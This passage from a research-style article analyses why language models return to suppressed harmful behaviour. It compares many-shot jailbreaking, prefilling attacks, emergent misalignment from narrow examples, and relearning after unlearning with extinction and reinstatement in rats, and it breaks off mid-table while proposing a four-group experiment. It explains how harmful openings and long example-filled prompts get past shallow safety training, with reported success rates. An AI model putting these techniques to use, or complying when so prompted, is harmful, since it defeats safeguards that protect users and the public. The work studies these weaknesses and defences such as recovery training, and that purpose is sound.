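| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic curve | 2.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian formula | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 16.3 |

The formulas fit whole curves almost equally well. The Bayesian formula was clearly better only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Given the first 10%, the power law did better for the three largest networks. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way.

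The fits were poorest on harmful requests, the test most relevant to safety. For Gemma 2B, a small chat model, every formula's typical error was larger than the average probability. For personality questions, errors were about 10% or less across the seven models. Part of this gap may arise because harmful answers were rare, and the same absolute error is a larger percentage of a smaller average.

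### Llama with and without safety training

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in a Base version, which was only pretrained, and an Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to both. For harmful requests and all three personality traits, the Instruct version had a lower prior, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the harmful task approached one in both versions. They concluded that instruction training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder for the model to learn that behaviour from a prompt.

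Their own estimates complicate this conclusion. If only the prior had changed, the other fitted numbers would be about the same in both versions:

| Test | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | Final probability, Base | Final probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
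| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

The final probability, p, is the level that the answer's probability approaches as examples accumulate. The personality rows give a range because the researchers fitted the trait and its opposite together. On harmful requests, the final probability was less than half as high in the Instruct version as in the Base version, so the Instruct version's training may have done more than lower a prior. On the personality questions, the final probability was higher in the Instruct version. With enough examples, it would match the pattern almost every time, while the Base version would match it only about 60% of the time.

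The efficiency figures do not show which version learned faster. The effect of an example depends on efficiency times the logarithm of p/q, and both p and q can differ between versions. Several combinations of these numbers can also produce nearly the same curve, especially when the fit is poor.

In the test of harmful requests, Arora and colleagues avoided grading whole answers by measuring only the probability of a short opening phrase that every harmful answer in the prompt shared. A model could learn to repeat the phrase without becoming more likely to complete a harmful answer, so the results may overstate the return of harmful behaviour. The personality tests are more informative because the researchers measured complete answers.

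### Revival or ordinary learning from examples?

The idea that harmful examples revive a suppressed behaviour is consistent with a lowered prior. On this reading, the model learns a harmful task in pretraining, safety training makes that task improbable, and examples in the prompt make it probable again. The model keeps the knowledge throughout, much as the meaning "shock" survives extinction in Bouton's account. The lightly trained small networks fit this reading best, because the researchers knew the networks had learned all five sources and estimated that their knowledge of the suppressed ones had changed little.

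But harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Anthropic gave the pretrained model from which it had developed Claude 2.0 six tests of logic, trivia, common sense and similar skills. More examples improved the model's answers along a power law, even though nobody had suppressed these abilities. In Claude 2.0, the exponents were also similar across the four categories of harmful request, despite their different content. We would expect this if the exponent mainly reflected how well a model learns from any examples.

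Anthropic also showed that a power law can arise without any suppressed behaviour. In its simplified account, one part of the network averages information from all the examples. The random error in this average shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows, and the expected success rate approaches its final value with a gap proportional to 1/n. Arora and colleagues object that this predicts an unbounded power law, whereas formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. The account may therefore be wrong in detail, but it still shows that the shape of a curve is poor evidence of whether a behaviour was previously suppressed.

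These explanations can overlap. In-context learning may often select a task the model already knows, in which case translating into French and answering harmfully both draw on pretraining. The model would already have had the ability to give harmful answers, but their return after many examples would not involve any mechanism specific to suppressed behaviour.

The stable exponent does not resolve the question either. Safety training barely changed the effect of each doubling of examples, but the model before safety training had already read harmful text, so it was not a naive control. None of these studies compared a suppressed behaviour in a large model with an equally unlikely one that had never been suppressed, a comparison equivalent to Bouton's matched cues.

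## Starting the model's answer for it

Many-shot prompting adds text before the request, while prefilling adds text after it, where the model would normally begin its answer. A few words there can have a large effect, because the probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those already in the answer. The probabilities depend only on the text, so an opening has the same effect whether the model wrote it or someone else supplied it.

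Suppose that a safety-trained model starts a compliant answer to a harmful request once in 100 tries and otherwise refuses, and that it finishes 60% of the compliant answers it starts. It then gives a harmful answer 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% of the time. On the negative log scale, the opening accounts for 4.6 of the total 5.1, and the rest of the answer for 0.5. If a tester supplies the opening, the rate rises from 0.6% to 60%, although the model has not changed.

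### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models resemble this example. They compared the safety-trained versions of two small models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, with the purely pretrained base versions. For each of 330 harmful requests, they collected a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave both versions of each model these answers and compared their next-token predictions at every position.

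Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v)/q(v)],

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the safety-trained model 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 2.2. If the models later give two possible tokens 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005.

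For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than later in the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*). Qi and colleagues call this pattern "shallow safety alignment". Such a model refuses reliably if it writes the first words itself, but its later predictions remain close to those of a model without safety training.

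When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content for 42% of the requests, as graded by GPT-4. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57%. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic also offered prefilling to Claude users at the time, as a way to steer its answers.

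### Why the opening changes most

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in set phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested how much these phrases achieve by themselves. They supplied refusal openings to the base models, which nobody had trained to refuse, and measured the percentage of harmful answers:

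| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the base models gave about as few harmful answers as the safety-trained models with no opening supplied (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). The base models had already learned in pretraining that a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing little more than the opening of its answers.

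Training a model on a written refusal also tends to affect the opening more than the rest. Training raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of the refusal has a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If later words have a probability of 0.9, it is only 0.1. Bach and colleagues add that an early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that handle it receive corrections from many parts of the answer, while a late token contributes only its own correction.

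The training material also leaves a gap, because people who write model answers do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the scoring rarely penalises one. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, once that token is in place, at one. The whole harmful answer then has a probability of zero, so a tester who let the model write its own opening would find nothing wrong.

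Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that much of the suppression depends on the opening of the answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful answers, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates of the weights. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The model could still learn from the rest of each harmful answer, but the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

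Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula offers another possible explanation for the small divergence late in the answer. Suppose that two models differ only in their prior for complying, which is one in two for the base model and one in a million for the safety-trained model, and that each token of a harmful answer is ten times likelier if the model is complying. After three such tokens, the probability of complying is 99.9% for the base model and 0.1% for the safety-trained model. After nine, it is at least 99.9% for both. The divergence would be large at the start and close to zero by the tenth token, even though training had changed only the prior. The harmful text would have outweighed the difference in priors, as harmful examples do in many-shot prompting.

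On this reading, shallow safety training and a lowered prior are two descriptions of the same change. The calculation matches the results only loosely, since it has the rate of harmful answers rising almost to 100%, while the measured rate levelled off at about 57%. Part of this gap may have little to do with safety training, since the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only about two thirds of the requests when no opening was supplied.

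### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If the weakness comes from a gap in the training material, filling the gap should reduce it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training steps on these examples, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse straight away, as usual. In the other half, they placed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. They also mixed in harmless requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful.

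The table gives the percentage of requests that led to harmful content before and after this recovery training:

| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. This alone would not show that the model had become safer, since KL divergence measures how far predictions have moved but not in which direction. The model's general abilities barely changed. For example, its score went from 25.5 to 25.2 on a test of school mathematics and from 46.3 to 46.6 on a broad test of knowledge.

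Recovery training also helped when the model began the answer itself. When the researchers supplied no opening and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, the original model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests, compared with 11.3% after recovery training. More random token choices sometimes take a model past its usual refusal, but a model trained to recover can still refuse partway through its answer.

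Bach and colleagues tested the same recovery training on Llama 2 7B Chat, where it reduced the success rate of prefilling from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their alternative, which penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, reduced it to 0.5%. The two results are too close to show that either method is better against prefilling.

In this test, Qi and colleagues supplied harmful openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 used in training, so the result does not show how the model would respond to much longer ones. It is similarly unclear how well Ackerman and Panickssery's training against harmful examples works with longer prompts. The recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful answers.

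In the Bayesian account, recovery training introduces a new kind of text, an answer that starts harmfully and ends in a refusal. A harmful opening then fits this kind of text as well as a fully compliant answer, so it is no longer good evidence that the model is complying. As with Bouton's occasional pairings during extinction, the training that suppresses the response now includes the reminder, which here is the harmful opening.

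Other methods can extend suppression further into the answer without written examples of recovery. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that trains the model in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the first 128 tokens of 200 harmful answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the staged version. The staged models also resisted prefilling better. The 200 answers came from the same source as the training data, so the models may have learned partly to avoid that style of answer. Even standard DPO caused some suppression beyond the twentieth token, perhaps because it trains on whole rejected answers rather than on refusals alone.

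### Recovery later in a conversation

A model that has completed one harmful answer may still refuse the next request, even though the earlier answer stays in the conversation as a harmful example. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning from Mistakes*, using 597 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 master's students tried to make Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model, misbehave. The students could use any kind of prompt, so the results cover more than prefilling.

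An automatic classifier found at least one unsafe answer in 202 of the conversations. In 87 of those, the model later gave a safe answer, which the researchers counted as a recovery. On average, the model gave unsafe answers for 1.6 turns before recovering and then stayed safe for 3.7 turns. A larger classifier found unsafe answers in 193 conversations and recoveries in 66 of them, with an average of 2.1 unsafe turns before recovery and 2.3 safe turns after it.

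The model could thus return to safe answers after a bad turn, but this is only weakly comparable to how quickly Rescorla and Cunningham's rats lost their restored fear, because a safe answer counted as a recovery even if the student had just asked something harmless. Both recoveries in Sorokoletova and colleagues' example conversation followed harmless requests. The students also tended to move on once an attempt had succeeded, so many conversations may have ended before the model could recover. The classifiers were unreliable too, matching the researchers' own judgements of the conversations only 77% and 70% of the time. A better test would repeat the same harmful request after a harmful answer and compare the result with the answer to that request in a fresh conversation.

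### A reward as a cue for a response

The closest animal parallel to prefilling is the free food pellet that makes a rat resume lever pressing after the pressing has been extinguished. The pellet might make the rat more active in general, remind it that pressing used to produce food, or act as a cue to press.

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reviews experiments from Balleine's group that distinguished between these explanations. In one, 15 rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution, in separate daily sessions. The researchers then made both levers available for 15 minutes without any rewards, and the rats pressed less and less. Next, once a rat had gone five seconds without pressing, they gave it a single pellet or drop of sugar solution. The wait ensured that the delivery would not reward a press. Over the next three minutes,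 the rats pressed the lever that had earned that reward more than the other one. If the reward had merely excited the rats, or disrupted extinction in general, they should have pressed both levers more.

In another experiment, the researchers made some rats thirsty instead of hungry before the test, so that dry pellets were worth less to them. As expected, these rats pressed less for pellets during extinction. But a free pellet still shifted their choices towards the pellet lever about as much as it did for hungry rats, so how well it brought back the response did not depend on how much the rats wanted it.

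The most informative experiment separated the reward before a press from the reward after it. Each training trial began with a free reward, and then a lever appeared. For eight of the rats, pellets preceded the lever that earned sugar, and sugar preceded the lever that earned pellets. When these rats received a free pellet after extinction, their choices shifted towards the lever that pellets had preceded and away from the lever that had earned them. Rats that got the same reward before and after each press shifted towards the lever that had earned the pellet. The difference between the groups was reliable, but the groups were small and the preference within each was not quite reliable.

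A free reward therefore seems to bring back a response because it used to come just before that response. In ordinary training, a rat eats a pellet and then presses the same lever again, so the pellet both follows and precedes presses of that lever. The two relationships can be separated only with a design like this. Balleine and Dezfouli add that the value of the reward a response earns still matters, but at a later stage. Making that reward less attractive made the rats press less vigorously but didn't change which lever they chose.

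Rewards that an animal earns by a different action, like free ones, can restore an extinguished response. Winterbauer and Bouton (2011), in *Mechanisms of resurgence II*, trained rats to press one lever for pellets and then extinguished the response. They later introduced a second lever, which earned 20 pellets and then nothing, and the rats went back to pressing the first. Similarly, the tests with more random token choices suggest that an opening a language model writes itself can lead to a harmful answer.

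The role of the surroundings is less clear. Baker and colleagues found that free pellets restored lever pressing less well if the rats received them outside the test chamber. Those pellets came before the test, so they could not serve as an immediate cue, and the rats may have needed to learn to expect food in the test chamber. But Abiero, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-selective reinstatement is predominantly context-independent*, found that the effect with two levers and two rewards depended little on the surroundings. This fits the idea that a reward can work in two ways, by leading the animal to expect food in a place and by signalling the next response. Prefilling resembles only the immediate signal, because the opening is always present when the model continues.

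### Retrieving a behaviour or continuing a text

A prefilled opening may work like the free pellet in a reinstatement experiment. In the model's pretraining text, such openings came just before the rest of a harmful answer, so supplying one would bring back a behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Alternatively, the model may have learned to continue any text consistently, and would do so here even if the behaviour had never been suppressed.

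The second reading is harder to dismiss for an opening than for a food pellet, because the opening is already part of the response. It is more like the first movement in a fixed sequence, such as pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that an animal may store such a sequence as a single unit.

Starting the Llama 2 base model's answers with a few words of refusal reduced harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Nobody had taught this model to refuse and then suppressed its refusals, so the opening was not reviving a suppressed response. A harmful opening might likewise produce a harmful answer through continuation alone. The base models are not naive controls for refusal, because their pretraining data included refusals, but they show that a large effect does not require a history of suppression.

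Some evidence suggests that a model can still draw on its safety training partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens a model's turn, inserted it at various points in harmful answers, and examined the model's internal activity there. A simple classifier could use the activity at the marker to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the harmful answer grew longer. Activity at the answer's ordinary words carried a much weaker signal. In training, refusals come straight after this marker, so it may serve as a reminder of safety training, like the visual cue from extinction that reduced spontaneous recovery in rats. But a model's activity can distinguish harmful text from harmless text even when the model is not about to refuse, and pretraining alone might teach it this distinction.

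Bach and colleagues tested more directly whether safety training affects the later tokens. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. This reduced the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method only enlarges differences that training has already made, so the small differences late in an answer must already have made safer text more likely. However, the intervention was strong, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, far above anything the original safety training had produced. Most of the tokens it penalised were punctuation and formatting rather than harmful words.

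Neither result shows whether an opening has more effect on a suppressed behaviour than on one that was merely rare. A researcher could settle this with a version of Bouton's matched comparison, by giving the same opening to a model that had lost the behaviour through safety training and to one that had only ever shown it rarely. If the behaviour became equally likely in both, consistent continuation would be enough to explain the effect. A larger increase in the first model would be evidence of retrieval.

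The experiments with two levers suggest using an opening that does not resemble the behaviour, so that continuation cannot explain the behaviour's return. Suppose a small model learns to give rude answers after the word "Blue" and flattering ones after "Green", and is later trained to answer politely and plainly after both. The researcher then supplies "Blue" as the first word of the model's answer to a new question, a form that the later training did not cover. Rudeness is not a natural continuation of the word itself, so a control model that never learned the pairing should stay polite. If the first model became rude but not flattering, the word would have retrieved the particular behaviour that used to follow it, as the pellet did in rats. If the first model stayed polite after "Blue" but both models became rude after a rude opening sentence, the return would look like continuation.

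## Harmful examples unrelated to the request

Of the kinds of re-exposure, harmful examples on other subjects most resemble giving a rat the shock without the tone, because the model cannot copy its answer from them. If harmful answers on one subject make a model comply with requests on another, the examples have brought back something broader than a particular answer, such as a general readiness to comply.

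### Examples from other topics

Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 on requests for help with deception, using prompts whose harmful examples came from other categories. Some prompts used only discrimination examples, while others used examples from every harmful category except deception. The mixed examples made Claude 2.0 comply about as often as deception examples did, but the discrimination examples were ineffective.

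The researchers repeated the mixed test with requests from all four categories. In most categories, the model complied less often than it did after examples from the request's own category, but compliance still rose steadily as they added examples. In their separate HarmBench test, examples from the same category also worked better than a mixture, especially in short prompts. The effect therefore carries over only partly between topics.

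A simple version of Rescorla and Cunningham's shared representation does not easily explain why the discrimination examples failed. If every harmful answer strengthened one internal feature behind all harmful behaviour, a long series of answers about discrimination should have worked too. Song and colleagues' theory of hidden causes fits better, because examples from a single topic do not show how far the behaviour extends beyond that topic.

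Suppose a model behaves as if its text came from one of three kinds of source. An ordinary source gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on any topic. A specialist does so 90% of the time on one topic and 1% on the others, and a generalist does so 90% of the time on every topic. Each specialist has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the generalist 1 in a million. Twelve harmful answers on a single topic practically rule out the ordinary source, but they fit the specialist on that topic and the generalist equally well, so the specialist remains 100 times more probable than the generalist. The chance of a harmful answer on a new topic is therefore about 2%. If the twelve answers are split equally across three topics, a specialist is very unlikely to have produced them all, and the chance of a harmful answer on a new topic is about 90%.

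On this reading, mixed examples revive a general readiness to comply, while narrow ones revive it only for their topic. But studies disagree on whether mixed examples work better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, compared examples from single topics, including crime, privacy and discrimination, with a mixture in open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They found no consistent advantage for the mixture. They suggest that their result may differ from Anthropic's because they used public datasets, while Anthropic generated new examples with a model that had not been trained to be harmless.

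### Reckless advice on unrelated questions

A narrow set of examples can sometimes affect behaviour on other topics. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". Afonin and colleagues later reported that narrow examples in a prompt could also produce it, and that instructions to prioritise the prompt made it stronger.

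Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether this effect comes from the harmful text itself or from the way the prompt presents it. Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them open-ended questions about the model's values, wishes or advice. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

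One version of the prompt presented the advice as a series of answers to users, with a space at the end for the next answer. The other presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts from documents. Liu and colleagues used ten separate sets of advice on each subject and collected 640 answers for each version from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the investment advice, 30.6% of the model's answers were misaligned when the prompt was a series of answers, compared with 0.6% when it was excerpts from documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

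The effect extended well beyond the subject of the examples. After excluding every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or acute distress, the researchers still found rates of 28.6% and 31.4% for the series of answers, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for the documents. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the series of answers, Gemini advised cutting off existing sources of support, but after the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar gap.

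In a further test with one set of investment advice, Liu and colleagues varied the presentation in more detail:

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| A series of answers to continue | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| A record of earlier answers, with no request to continue | 3.9 |

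The question-and-answer layout was therefore not enough to cause the effect. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked the model to continue the pattern in the documents, it gave misaligned answers to 54.3% of the unrelated questions. The same request with safe documents of matching length produced no misaligned answers, so the effect required both harmful content and a reason for the model to imitate it.

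The harmful text had almost no effect when nothing in the prompt led the model to continue it. This is an important difference from reinstatement, where a shock hurts the rat whether or not it fits a pattern. Bouton's view that the surroundings determine which meaning an animal retrieves could accommodate this result if the way the text is presented counts as part of the surroundings. A simpler explanation is that the model imitates harmful behaviour when the prompt encourages imitation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict the same results.

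Susceptibility also varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between answers and documents than Gemini (10.9 percentage points for investments), while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight investment examples and weakened with more, as the model began to refuse. In many-shot prompting, by contrast, each added example makes a harmful answer more likely, following a power law.

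Liu and colleagues' results do not directly contradict Anthropic's failure with narrow examples, because the two teams measured different things. Anthropic tested whether Claude 2.0 would comply with a request that it would normally refuse. The users in Liu and colleagues' test mostly asked for nothing harmful, so Gemini usually had no reason to refuse. The examples changed something closer to how Gemini advised people than to its readiness to comply. It is also unclear whether they revived a suppressed behaviour, since nobody compared Gemini with a naive control that had never learned to give reckless advice.

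### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control over a model's history. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned misaligned behaviour from narrow training data. Later training on harmless data could make them appear safe in ordinary tests, but a range of bad behaviours returned when the researchers added cues from the original training to their questions. These behaviours went beyond the training examples, so the cues brought back more than memorised answers. This is closer to renewal than to reinstatement, because the cues came from the situation in which the models learned the behaviour and did not have to be harmful themselves.

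*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that different harmful behaviours depend on the same part of a model. The researchers pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by disabling selected weights, then compared it with an unpruned version after both had been fine-tuned narrowly on bad advice. In their examples, the unpruned model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while the pruned model's answers were substantially better. A shared mechanism would make a general readiness to produce harmful responses plausible, but the experiment does not show that harmful examples in a prompt activate it.

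### Harmful text or a long prompt?

A long prompt could weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful, because a model might follow its safety training less consistently after tens of thousands of tokens of any kind. An experiment on harmful examples therefore needs a harmless comparison prompt of the same length, much as an experiment on reinstatement needs a comparison group of animals that wait just as long without the shock.

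Kim and colleagues compared prompts of up to 128,000 tokens filled with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture, ordinary prose or meaningless text. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests that models had refused in a short prompt. How often the attack succeeded depended mainly on the length of the prompt. The number of examples at a given length mattered much less, and in the Llama models harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones. As prompts grew longer, the success rate fell over part of the range before rising again near the maximum.

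If harmless or meaningless text can have the same effect, the return of suppressed behaviour resembles Pavlov's disinhibition, in which an unrelated touch or sound brought back the extinguished response, more than it resembles reinstatement. Kim and colleagues suggest that a series of answers may give a model a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. This might explain the effect of harmless questions and answers, but not the effect of meaningless prose, which contains no answers to imitate.

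However, their main prompts also contained an instruction that encouraged harmful behaviour. With a neutral instruction, the models showed little harmful behaviour until the prompt approached its maximum length. The main results may therefore show that longer prompts make a model more likely to follow a harmful instruction, not that length alone brings harmful behaviour back.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful examples led it to give more harmful answers than harmless examples did, as the pattern-continuation account predicts. The instruction-trained version was more resistant than the base version to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Instruction training thus changed which text had an effect as well as the size of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training only lowers the prior probability of harmful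 behaviour, because harmless examples should not count as evidence for such behaviour.

Other results show that length cannot explain everything. Anthropic's prompts with only discrimination examples were also long, yet they did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception. Liu and colleagues found their effect with as few as two examples, and each of their safe documents was within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. Length and content may both matter, to degrees that depend on the model.

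The comparison text also has to be neutral, so that it does not itself change how the model responds. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a paper on AI agents with long prompts, distinguishes between random tokens, unrelated books, material relevant to the task and series of other tasks. The paper points out that relevant material could give the model hints or, if it concerns fraud or hate speech, make the model more likely to refuse. Random tokens avoid this problem, but they are unlike anything a user would normally write, so they may disturb the model in other ways.

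### Sentence structure and unlearned facts

Two texts on different topics can have a similar form, which may explain some of what looks like transfer between topics. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested topic and form separately in the models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The researchers compared two sets of harmless material to see which would bring back the authors' names. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in sentences structured like the original questions.

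They measured similarity of form as

1 − d/L,

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

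Training on the questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a little training on these questions brought names back, while even prolonged training on other details about the same authors brought back none. Because this was further training rather than prompting, it is closer to reacquisition with similar cues than to in-context re-exposure.

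Earlier work using a benchmark called BLUR had found that topic mattered most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes this largely to unequal amounts of training, because the sets closest in topic were also larger and led to more weight updates. With equal training, their advantage largely disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin-like filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

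The researchers attribute the effect to which part of the answers unlearning had suppressed. The answers used nearly the same sentence and differed mainly in the name at the end. Unlearning made the repeated words much less likely but affected the names less. When the researchers supplied the repeated words, the models produced the forgotten name about 90% of the time. Training on sentences of the same form would also have made those words likely again, so the models could produce the names without being taught them again.

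They then repeated the unlearning with questions in many different forms. This suppressed the names themselves as well as the repeated words. Supplying the opening recovered about 30% of the names after 25 steps and none after further unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, training on similarly constructed questions also no longer brought the names back.

This suggests another explanation for Anthropic's discrimination examples. The sample answer printed for discrimination is an argument in continuous prose, while those for deception and two other categories are numbered steps. The discrimination examples may have failed to affect requests for deception because they differed in form as well as topic, and a mixture of categories would have included numbered steps. One sample per category is weak evidence, and form may matter less in a prompt than in training. A direct test would vary topic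 and sentence structure independently.

### Refusals, warnings and erasure

If harmful examples restore suppressed behaviour the way new shocks restore fear, a suitable event after them should cancel their effect. Rescorla and Cunningham erased restored fear by presenting a feared light without a shock, after the new shocks and shortly before the test. The equivalent in a prompt would be a different harmful request followed by a refusal, placed between the harmful examples and the final request.

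Anthropic tested the opposite order, placing 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, before the harmful examples. With 205 harmful examples, this reduced Claude 2.0's compliance only from 61% to 54%, whereas a warning before the examples and another after the final request reduced it to 2%. The paper describes the requests in this test both as deception alone and as all the harmful categories. The starting rate of 61% fits the second description better, because Claude 2.0's average across the four categories had been about 59% with 205 examples, compared with 73% for deception.

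The refusals do not reproduce erasure because they came before the event they were meant to cancel. In Rescorla and Cunningham's account, a new shock restores the representation of shock no matter how much extinction had weakened it. Refusals at the start of a prompt are therefore like a few extra extinction trials before the shock. Pavlov found that deeper extinction took more doses of food or acid to undo, so if the comparison holds, we would expect roughly the small reduction observed.

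The effect could also be small because the prompt contained 205 harmful answers and only 20 refusals. If each harmful answer tripled the odds of harmful behaviour and each refusal divided them by three, the refusals would cancel only 20 of the harmful answers, wherever the refusals appeared in the prompt. The researchers did not report a test with the refusals at the end, so the effect of these numbers cannot be separated from the effect of order.

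The warnings are also a poor match for erasure, although one of them came at the right time. A warning is an instruction about how to treat what the model has read, and an experimenter cannot give a rat such an instruction about the shocks it has received. Anthropic did not report the effect of each warning separately. Liu and colleagues found that an instruction could work without a reminder at the end. They used a system message, which a developer places ahead of the user's text, to mark the harmful material as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none in 105 answers in each of four conditions. They tested different models and harmful behaviours from Anthropic's, but the result makes it unlikely that position alone explains why Anthropic's warnings worked so much better than its refusals.

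A closer test of erasure would place the same refusals before the harmful examples in one prompt and after them in another. It would also need an equivalent of Rescorla and Cunningham's neutral light, which could be a harmless question with an ordinary answer in the same position as the refusals. If this exchange reduced compliance as much as a refused harmful request did, the interruption would be enough to explain the effect.

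## Telling a revived behaviour from a newly learned one

Rescorla and Cunningham could trace the return of fear to earlier learning because the same shocks did not make animals fear a neutral light. Bouton's control with a weakly trained tone made it unlikely that shocks simply amplify any existing fear. Experiments on language models can use counterparts of both controls and also control for prompt length.

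### An experiment with four groups

The behaviour should be one that the model could not have picked up from ordinary text. A harmless choice would be the habit of ending every answer about plants with an invented word. Starting from copies of one small model, a researcher would create four groups:

| Group | Training | Prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Learns the habit thoroughly, then trains on plain answers until the habit is rare | Examples of the habit |
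| Naive | Never learns the habit, but trains on the same plain answers | Examples of the habit |
| Weak | Learns the habit only until it is as rare as in the suppressed group | Examples of the habit |
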